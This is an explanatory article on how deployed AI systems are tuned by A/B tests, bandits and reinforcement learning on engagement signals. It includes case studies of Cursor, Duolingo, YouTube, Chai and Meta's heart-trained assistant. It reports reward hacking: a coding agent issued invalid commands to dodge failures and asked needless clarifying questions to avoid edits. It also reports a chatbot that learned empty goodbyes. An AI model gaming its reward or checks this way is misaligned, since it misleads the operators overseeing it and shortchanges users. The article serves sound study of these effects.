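# How deployed AI systems are optimised for engagement and influence

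## What is a closed loop between an AI system and its users?

In a closed loop between an AI system and its users, people's responses to the system change it, and the changed system then prompts their next responses. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, have worked this way for years, as have notifications and online advertising, and chatbots are a more recent example.

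A chat app can answer a question about dinner and stop, or it can also offer to write a shopping list. Its operator can use a closed loop to decide how replies should end. The loop has four steps. First, the system acts, in this case by ending some replies with an offer. Second, the operator's servers record what people do next, such as typing another message, pressing the thumbs-up, closing the app or reopening it days later. Each recorded act is called a user signal. Third, staff or software update the app so that whatever preceded the better user responses happens more often. Fourth, the operator releases the changed app, and people's reactions to the new endings go into the same logs.

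If offers bring more messages, and the operator counts messages, offers will spread even if nobody decides that the app should keep people talking. ChatGPT did acquire roughly this habit. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 model in mid-March 2026 to cut down on "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which hints at a further answer. The update suggests that a chatbot's operator watches and adjusts the wording of its replies. It doesn't prove that a loop produced the teasers, since language models pick up phrasing from many places.

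### What the operator counts

The effects of a closed loop depend largely on which responses count as better. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, sessions or minutes. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as seven days. Conversion is when a user takes the action the operator wants, such as buying, subscribing or donating.

These may not rise together. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports a test of a shopping assistant on real customers. Its developers defined engagement as the average number of rounds of interaction in a session, and a new way of steering the dialogue made conversations longer. Conversion also rose, but too little to distinguish from chance. Even simple usage counts can be hard to interpret. Jeunen and Pokharna (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where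 to Find Them*, ask whether a change that leads to fewer but longer sessions, with more views but fewer engagements, is good or bad. Companies usually settle such questions with a single "North Star" metric, such as long-term growth or revenue.

Long-term growth takes a long time to observe, so companies use a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the one that matters. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects current practice from 15 online platforms. In its standard case, a team wants to know how a new ranking algorithm will affect daily users six months from now, but has only seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to go on. The paper adds that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they change a model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). For anyone who cares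 about the user, six months of activity is itself a proxy for whether the app did anyone any good.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

In the fast loop, an algorithm updates the system from the logged responses without a person approving each change. In the slow loop, employees think of a change, test it on some users and release whichever version does better.

Fast loops often rely on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that a system uses to choose its next action or reply. A reward is a number that scores each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. For the chat app, the reward might be 1 if the user sends another message and 0 if not. Training would then shift the policy towards endings that get an answer.

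The programming editor Cursor has a real loop of this type. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

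0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion when acceptance is likelier than that and show nothing otherwise, although nobody wrote a 25% rule into it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version in front of users and collect the data for the next update. The model that came out of this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted 28% more of those it made, in relative terms. That looks like a loop working in the user's favour: fewer interruptions, and better ones.

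People don't rate most of what they see, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate or react to a response. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a procedure in which the model being trained generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the first model in small steps according to the scores. This forms a closed loop with users when the judgements behind the reward model come from the people who use the product and the new version goes back to them. If paid raters supplied the judgements, it is ordinary training.

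A reward can also go up for the wrong reasons, which is called reward hacking. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a case from Cursor's coding agent, which the company can retrain on user responses and release again as often as every five hours. The training process originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

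The slow loop is more familiar. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI said that the tone and conversational flow of a March 2026 release directly reflected user feedback. In November, Schwartz reported in *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats* (2026) that the company was trying out several layouts in ChatGPT, including one with a button for seeing more of an answer. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes personalised opening lines for a chatbot, so that people who open the app but type nothing have something to respond to. Its developers tested it for more than a month on one of the world's largest chatbot products and found that more users started a conversation and that measures of their later activity also rose.

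One such test yields little more than a decision on whether to ship a change, so it may put little pressure on a product by itself. But according to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on the subject, compares the process to climbing a hill whose height is the chosen metric. It reports that most gains are between 0.1% and 2%. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, several hundred people worked to raise a single metric by 2% a year.

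One of the two loops can also run inside the other. Cursor's staff tested a retrained version of their coding agent in an ordinary experiment, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

### Why companies experiment at all

The slow loop works through A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare a metric between them. There are good reasons to run these tests, and they apply equally to a company that only wants to help its users.

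People are bad at guessing what will work. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a longer headline for advertisements. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that it raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. More often, ideas do worse than expected. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

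The other reason is that it is easy to draw the wrong conclusions about causes from logs alone. Subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more crashes and are also more likely to stay. Random assignment removes this kind of confusion, because how heavily people use the product doesn't affect which version they get. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in their version. Kohavi and Longbotham argue that releasing an untested change is also an experiment, just an inefficient one without a proper comparison group. This seems right as a defence of testing, though it leaves open whether it was decent to try the change on people at all.

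### A worked example

The chat app's operator picks 100,000 users at random and gives 50,000 of them the plain endings (the control) and 50,000 the endings with an offer (the treatment). Each person stays in the same group on every visit. The operator also sets a seven-day readout window, the period over which it will count responses before deciding. When the window closes, 15,000 people in the control group (30.0%) and 15,300 in the treatment group (30.6%) have come back.

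The estimated effect is the difference between the two means, 0.6 percentage points. Could luck have produced it? The standard error says how far such a difference typically strays by chance. With an overall return rate of 30.3%, it is

√(0.303 × 0.697 × 2/50,000) ≈ 0.00291,

or about 0.29 percentage points. Dividing the effect by it gives *z* = 0.006/0.00291 ≈ 2.06. If the endings made no difference at all, a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, would turn up in about 4% of tests. The usual cut-off is 5%, which corresponds to a *z* of 1.96, so the result counts as statistically significant and the offers ship to everyone.

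The 95% confidence interval, the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.03 to 1.17 percentage points. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments. For an app with 100 million users, that means between 30,000 and 1.17 million extra people returning within the week. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that offers raise the return rate, but quite unsure by how much.

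This test is somewhat small for its purpose. If the true effect were exactly 0.6 points, a test of this size would detect it only a little more than half the time. Experiments are commonly planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which here would take about 92,000 users per group. A company that runs thousands of tests also faces the opposite risk, that some useless changes will pass by luck. Bing's relevance team dealt with this by rerunning each apparent success and crediting only the result of the rerun.

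### What the winning number leaves out

Even if the offers really do bring people back, the operator still knows nothing about any harm it did not measure. Metrics can also mislead badly. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug at Bing that showed one group of users very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Bing's executives judged progress partly by search share and revenue. The engineers knew about the bug, so they were not misled, and they recommended judging experiments by sessions per user instead, on the theory that satisfied people come back. Similarly, people may send a chatbot more messages because its first answer failed.

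Companies also set guardrail metrics, such as the number of crashes, that a new version must not make worse. These help, but somebody has to think of each harm first and find a way to count it, which is difficult for harms that the logs don't record, such as lost sleep.

The evidence on what happens after day seven is more reassuring than one might expect, at least about the company's own metrics. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Practitioners convened by Sigerson and colleagues mostly agreed that effects seldom change sign. They suspected that the published literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories, but conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce.

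The reversals that do occur tend to involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, with impressions about 0.4% higher, but after two years it was less active than the others. When Facebook sent people only the relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. If Facebook had judged by activity in a seven-day test, it would probably have picked the wrong version both times. Even a two-year test of this kind only measures use, and someone may keep using the app for two years because it has changed what they want or become a habit they regret.

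An average can also hide harm to a small group, as *Beyond ATE* (2025) warns about A/B tests in general. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 people in the treatment group find the offers unbearable, and their return rate drops from 30% to 20%. If the rate for the other 49,000 rises from 30% to 30.8%, the total is still 15,300 and the test result is unchanged. An analyst who compared those 1,000 with their counterparts in the control group would clearly see the drop (*z* is about 5). With only 100 such people in each group, the same drop gives a *z* of about 1.6 and would look like noise.

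The analyst also needs a way to identify these people. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend checking for groups that respond differently. Their example is a change that works in most browsers but breaks an old version of Internet Explorer. Servers routinely log the browser, but not whether someone is recently bereaved, or is fourteen and gave a false age. The harm also may not appear as a drop in the metric. Someone who opens the app forty times a day and wishes they could stop counts as one returning user, the same as someone who came back for another recipe.

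## How does reinforcement learning decide what will bring a person back?

A bandit algorithm moves people towards the better version while data are still coming in, whereas an A/B test keeps half its users on the worse version until the measurement period ends. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme*, a 2020 account of how the language app picks its practice reminders, explains the idea with a player who tries many machines, tracks the payouts and gradually puts more tokens into the ones that pay best. In Duolingo's case, each machine is a pre-written reminder and a payout is a completed lesson.

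The hard part is deciding how long to keep trying the other slot machines, since one that paid badly at first may have done so by chance. The delivery company DoorDash faced this problem when it messaged its couriers to get them to work. With a model that only predicted who would respond, DoorDash would keep messaging couriers already known to respond and wouldn't learn who else would.

### Thompson sampling

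One common solution is Thompson sampling, in which the algorithm picks each option in proportion to the current probability that it is the best one (*StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies*, 2016).

Suppose an operator has sent two wordings of a reminder to 100 people each. Twelve people opened wording A and 18 opened wording B. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each wording's true open rate. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts from the distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each opened reminder adds 1 to the first number, and each unopened one adds 1 to the second. The distribution is now Beta(13, 89) for wording A and Beta(19, 83) for wording B, with means of 12.7% and 18.6%.

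For the next message, the algorithm draws one random rate from each wording's distribution and uses the wording with the higher draw. B's draw exceeds the other by an average of 5.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 5.1, so B gets roughly 88% of the next messages.

In an A/B test, the same data would be inconclusive (*z* is about 1.2), and the messages would still be split equally. If the open rates stayed the same until each wording had gone to 1,000 people, B's share would pass 99.9%. If A caught up, B's share would fall again. Thompson sampling also wastes few tries on options that are clearly bad. In a three-option example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it picks the options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it effectively drops the second option but keeps testing the third, whose value is still uncertain.

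The bandit described so far uses the same odds for every user. A contextual bandit also uses features of the user and the moment, such as the language someone is learning, to estimate each option's payoff. Duolingo analysed about 200 million reminders and found that "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English.

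Duolingo's engineers first had to fix two problems in choosing which reminder to send. Learners on long streaks tend to do their lesson whatever the app sends them, which makes reminders written for people on streaks look more effective than they are. The engineers therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. The second problem was that an ordinary bandit algorithm finds the best option and repeats it, but reminders become less effective with repetition. Duolingo's version is therefore less likely to choose reminders that a person has seen recently. The company says that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often.

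### Counting later visits

Duolingo Research's released data record whether each person "converted" within two hours of the reminder. A reminder that gets someone to do a lesson today would count as a success even if it annoyed them into deleting the app next week. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), which describes Facebook's platform for this kind of work, treats contextual bandits as the special case of reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step, so longer horizons need full reinforcement learning.

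At each step *t*, the system observes a state *s*, which might include when a person last opened the app and how many notifications they have had today. It takes an action *a*, such as sending a notification or holding it back, and receives a reward *r*. The person's situation then changes, partly because of the action, and the next step begins. Training looks for the policy with the highest average discounted return:

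*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With daily steps and *γ* = 0.9, a visit a week from now counts 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 times as much as a visit today.

Suppose that a notification raises the chance that someone opens the app today by 10 percentage points, and that the reward is 1 for each day with a visit. People who turn notifications off never turn them back on, and they make 0.1 fewer visits per day from the next day on. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.98, the operator loses 0.1 × (0.98 + 0.98² + …) = 4.9 discounted visits when someone turns them off. Sending the notification is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the person turns notifications off by less than 0.1/4.9, or about 2 percentage points. With *γ* = 0.5, the same loss counts as only 0.1 visits, and the policy would send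 the notification almost regardless of that risk. A bandit algorithm that counts only today's reward would always send it.

Reinforcement learning suits retention because it can optimise for a payoff that comes days after the action and depends on what the system does in between. This also means that a policy can earn reward by changing what people want. The New Statesman quoted Minmin Chen, a researcher on YouTube's recommender, as saying in 2019 that it could "lead the users towards a different state".

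### Learning from an older policy's logs

A recommender has to learn from real people, whereas a chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. Most of the recommender's data come from whatever policy was running before, so its logs contain a lot of data on the items that policy tended to show and little on anything else.

The usual correction is to multiply each logged example by an importance weight, the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy sent 98% of reminders in the morning and 2% in the evening, and the operator is considering one that sends half in the evening. Evening reminders in the log get a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25 and morning ones 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51. Of 1,000 logged reminders, people opened 147 of the 980 morning ones (15%) and 4 of the 20 evening ones (20%). The weighted estimate for the new policy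 is

(147 × 0.51 + 4 × 25)/1,000 ≈ 17.5%,

halfway between the two rates, as it should be. But if just one more person had opened an evening reminder, the estimate would have jumped to 20%. One more morning opening would have moved it by 0.05 points. Large weights make estimates unstable because a few lucky or unlucky people end up speaking for thousands. Capping the weights at 10 would make the estimate steadier, at the price of bias: it would come out at 11.5%, which is far too low.

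Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, built this correction into one of the models that propose videos on YouTube. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, directly adjusts the policy's probabilities so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. In a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, they trained a new policy on logs from an old one that mostly showed the worst items. Without the correction, the new policy settles on showing each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it, which works out to less than 5% of the time for the best item. With the correction, it learned to pick the best item.

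The exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for the person's later recommendations, but the resulting weight can quickly become very large. Ten ratios of 2, for example, give a weight of 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, the time people spent watching fell by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) returns to multiplying ratios over several steps, so the trade-off between an exact correction and manageable weights is still unsettled.

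In YouTube's tests on real users, the basic correction nearly tripled the share of proposed videos that the old model hadn't favoured. Watch time didn't change significantly, but people viewed 0.53% more videos, which the researchers took as a sign of more enjoyment. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. The researchers counted that as an improvement too. Both changes may have been good for viewers, but if a rise in either number counts as success, the numbers are weak evidence of enjoyment.

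Facebook used a different family of methods for push notifications. Its earlier system predicted clicks and similar responses. The system that Gauci and colleagues describe estimates the total future reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, counting later rewards for less, and sends the notification if the difference is large enough. The reward is based on activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The first version learned from the old system's logs and performed no better than that system, but it improved on it as it retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. Facebook reported a "significant improvement" without giving a percentage. A controller kept the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so the gain probably came from choosing better notifications rather than from sending more.

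### Signals that stand in for retention

Few deployed systems wait weeks for a reward, because by then each person has seen thousands of other things and nobody can tell which of them mattered. YouTube's "long term" reward, for example, covered 4 to 10 hours. Instead of waiting, operators reward a surrogate, which is a proxy metric that predicts retention. Developers who train chatbots on users' reactions must also choose between waiting and using a surrogate.

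Clicks, the obvious signal to optimise, are not a very good guide to whether a person will come back. *PushGen* (2025) reports a test at the Chinese video app Kuaishou in which a language model wrote the notifications. Click-through rose by 14.08%, but the number of daily users rose by only 0.067%. The first version of *HGenPush* (2026), a later Kuaishou system for choosing what to put in notifications, raised daily users by more (0.126%) with a much smaller rise in clicks (about 1%).

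An operator could search its logs for behaviour that correlates with staying, but heavy users would distort the results, as they did with Office 365's crashes. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from ordinary usage data often got the long-term effect of advertising wrong, sometimes including its direction. The practitioners they convened preferred surrogates learned from past long experiments, though few companies have run enough of them. For many purposes, the simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-term metric itself, was hard to beat.

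A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team starts to aim at it. One practitioner gave the example of a company that finds that people active at day 7 tend to be active at day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people are then active at day 7, but this no longer predicts whether they will be active at day 60.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, chose its surrogates. The researchers studied people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers built roughly 1,000 candidate measures of what people did on the day in between and trained a model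 to predict who would make this change. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Raw counts were misleading because someone who sees more images will also click on more of them. The researchers therefore compared each person's actions per image shown with that person's own recent rate. Clicks and light browsing across many topics had predicted more use when measured by raw counts, but predicted less use under the new measure. Saving images and following chains of related ones predicted more use under both measures.

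Pinterest built three rewards from this. The first is a discounted sum of later actions in the same session, such as saves, downloads and screenshots. The second is a penalty for images that people open and abandon almost at once without doing anything useful afterwards. The third rewards engagement with images unlike a person's established interests. Pinterest in effect kept the objective of reinforcement learning but didn't use policy gradients, which its engineers consider hard to train and to deploy across different parts of the app. Instead, it trained ordinary prediction models on the new signals and in most cases added the predictions to the score that ranks the images.

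The tests on Pinterest's home feed used 1.5% of traffic and ran for three to four weeks. The gains were:

| Reward | Successful sessions | Time spent in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned images | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A session counts as "successful" if it includes at least one action such as searching, saving or opening an image. These actions overlap with the ones the rewards encourage, so the first column is nearly a measure of whether the system does what its engineers trained it to do. The number of weekly users is a better test of retention. It rose by 0.1% with the deeper-session reward on the home feed and by about 0.11% when Pinterest applied the same reward to notifications.

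Pinterest first applied the penalty to any image abandoned within one second. Overall home-feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less. These users often saved or clicked even after opening an image for only half a second to a second, so Pinterest lowered their threshold to half a second, and the trend turned positive for both less active and more active users. The overall average had hidden the harm to less active users, which Pinterest found because it broke its results down by how active people were and kept measuring after the first good result.

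### When to send a message

Notifications reach people who are doing something else, so timing matters more than it does in a feed. People also switch notifications off if they get too many. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues therefore applied reinforcement learning to the timing of Twitter's notifications and reported better retention.

*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler now running at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, which has over a billion users. The system sets a time to next consider each person. When that time comes, it decides whether to send a notification and sets the next time. Checking every user every second would take too much computation, and a plan drawn up the day before can't react to what the person does. The reward is positive when someone becomes active and negative when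 they turn notifications off, and staff can change the balance between the two without retraining the model.

In a 14-day test, the new scheduler increased the number of days people were active by 0.2843% compared with Douyin's previous scheduler, and reduced the number of people who turned notifications off by 1.9089%. Notifications sent within 20 minutes of another became 36% less common. These changes seem to benefit both the company and its users relative to the old scheduler, though the paper classes 1 to 20 notifications a day as "moderate". One change to the training cut the share of people getting more than 30 a day by 9.3%, and the share getting none by 4.1%.

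The longest trial, reported in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026), followed 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app for 11 months. A random 90% got messages from an automated system that used Thompson sampling to choose the content, hour, frequency and channel (push notification, email or text message). The other 10% got the company's usual messages. For the first four months, marketers kept supplying greetings, offers and tones of voice for the system to combine, and adjusted the audiences and strategy. For the remaining seven, the system ran without them, using the material they had already supplied.

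While the marketers were involved, people in the automated group opened the app directly from a notification on 65.3% more days than the comparison group. Days with any positive engagement rose by 2.8%, and days with a conversion by 0.3%. The first gain may be so much larger because notifications account for a small share of all visits, or because many of the people who tapped them would have opened the app anyway. After the marketers stepped back, the first two gains fell to 57% and 2.4%. The gain in conversions fell to 0.2%, with a margin of error of ±0.27, so it could have been zero.

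The paper concludes that people supply the new ideas and software can preserve the gains for some months. This fits the trend, in which the advantage grew in the first phase, held for about four months and then declined. But no group kept its marketers for all 11 months, so some of the decline might have happened even with them, for instance because the people easiest to win back had already returned. All three researchers work for aampe, the company whose system they tested.

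### How much a fraction of a percent is worth

For an individual, most of these effects are tiny. Someone who opens Douyin on 200 days a year would open it on about half a day more if the 0.2843% increase applied evenly. For an app that 700 million people open on a typical day, the same percentage is about 2 million more people a day. Gains like this can also build up, but adding the published percentages together is risky. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that at YouTube each improved system became the control for the next test, so the separate gains don't sum to a total.

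Only very large companies can detect effects this small. In the earlier chat-app example, 30% of users came back within a week. Without statistical methods that reduce noise, an operator would need about 37 million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% relative rise in that rate.

Employees of the firm that runs or sells each system measured all the gains from live tests described here and chose to publish them. Duolingo released its 200 million logged reminders for others to study, but outsiders can't rerun the tests on its users. The comparison groups got an earlier or standard version of the same service, so Douyin's test shows that its new scheduler beats its old one, but not whether people would be better off with two notifications a day, or none.

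## How are chatbots trained on the reactions of their own users?

To train a chatbot on its users' reactions, an operator chooses a reaction to count, trains a reward model to predict it from logged conversations, uses that model to pick or reinforce replies, and tests the result on live users. Chai, an app where people talk to characters written as friends, mentors or fictional figures, was doing this by early 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the method and its trial on GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by current standards.

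Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so Chai's researchers took their labels from conversation logs. In one version, they marked the last two replies of every conversation as not engaging and all the earlier ones as engaging, assuming that the last replies had led the user to stop. This is crude, because people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the replies. It also marks nearly every goodbye as not engaging, since goodbyes come at the end.

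But the labels were free and plentiful. Chai Research reported on its blog that one day's use produced about 14 million requests to regenerate a reply, 2.1 million edited replies, 700,000 star ratings and 6 million ended conversations. The venture capital firm a16z explained its stake in a similar app partly by predicting, in *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), that companies that fed engagement back into their models would be "among the biggest winners".

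### Picking the best of several replies

For each message from a user, GPT-J generated four candidate replies, Chai's reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-*N* selection (here *N* = 4), didn't change GPT-J itself.

Selection alone can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose 5% of GPT-J's candidate replies end with a question and the reward model always scores those highest. The user then sees a question whenever at least one of the four candidates ends with one, which happens 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time. With 16 candidates, it happens 56% of the time.

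In Chai's tests, going from four candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by roughly another 14% but quadrupled the cost of writing replies. One extra second of waiting also shortened conversations by 3%, so the researchers mostly stayed with four. Using ten times as many logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times the size added about 5.

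The best results were conversations up to 70% longer than without a reward model, and a rise of more than 30% in the share of new users who were still active on day 30. The retention test had at least 10,000 new users in each group. The paper's summary presents the longer conversations as the cause of the better retention, but the two figures come from different experiments. One 30-day experiment measured both outcomes for three reward models, each trained to predict something different:

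| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most, by 23.6%, raised retention least, by 12.1%. Another model lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these two models, though it could explain the gap between 24.7% and a third model's 30.3%. Chai normally used conversation length to decide which reward models to test for retention, so it would probably have screened out the model that lengthened conversations by only 3.6%.

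Chai's average also excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have dominated it. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations had more than 500 messages and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Excluding long conversations was statistically sensible, but it meant the metric contained no information about the app's heaviest users.

Even a click on "regenerate" is ambiguous. Chai treats it as a complaint, but according to MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, users of its role-play apps Talkie and Xingye press the button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, until they get the scene they want. Those users may be the most absorbed. Chai's retention results suggest that treating a retry as a complaint worked well enough there, but the same label might teach a model the wrong behaviour in another app.

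### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant to get more of these hearts.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them seemed more likely to stay. New users who marked a 10 percentage point higher share of replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis adjusted for factors such as how many messages people sent on the first day, but the result is still only a correlation.

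The researchers trained the reward model on a million logged replies. Heart reactions are so rare that the researchers oversampled replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the training examples. When the model compared a reply that had received a heart with one that hadn't, it scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. However, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it tended to score proper refusals low because users seldom reward refusals.

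Han and colleagues therefore combined the reward model for hearts with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on the judgements of paid annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. During training, the assistant wrote four replies to each prompt and learned to imitate the one that scored best. This is best-of-N selection again, but here it changes the model itself. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from where it started.

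Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million messages for each:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is far larger than chance would explain. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, but the calculation treats every message as independent. Meta randomised users, not messages, and one user can give dozens of hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and might include zero.

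The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These are percentages of a reward model's score, which has no natural zero, so they are hard to interpret directly. In this type of model, a difference of *d* between two replies' scores corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*d*) that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring one. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline. If the gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, or about 52% for the moderate version. The assistant became somewhat less helpful, but the drop was less drastic than "16%" suggests. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the violation rate rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both heart-trained versions.

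Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In these conversations, users are most likely to be lonely or upset, and a good answer is hardest to define.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often give a heart as they leave. The reward model learned this correlation, and the assistant learned to say goodbye. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time. Another reply answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

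Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Ending conversations and asking fewer questions is roughly the opposite of what people fear from engagement optimisation. Training on Meta's hearts made the chatbot say goodbye too often, whereas training on Chai's labels should make a chatbot avoid goodbyes, because they mark the last replies of a conversation as failures. Optimising for a reaction can therefore have quite different effects from optimising for time spent, so knowing only that a chatbot learns "from user feedback" isn't enough to predict how its behaviour will change.

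The extra hearts are also weak evidence about retention, which Han and colleagues used to justify the signal. The correlation was for a 10-point difference in a person's share of hearts, but the aggressive version raised the overall share by only 0.028 points. Taken at face value, the correlation implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The published results don't include direct measurements of retention or time spent in the three groups.

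Cursor's coding agent, which had learned to issue invalid commands, also developed a second reward hack. The agent lost reward for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, Jackson and colleagues report. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more. The agent asked too many, unlike another assistant whose badly specified reward had made it ask too few, and its rate of editing fell steeply. The engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

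Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. That is plausible for code, where a programmer can see that the agent hasn't edited the file, but much less plausible when users enjoy the hack. Users are unlikely to complain about an unearned compliment, and may well respond with a heart reaction.

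### Fifteen versions of a character model

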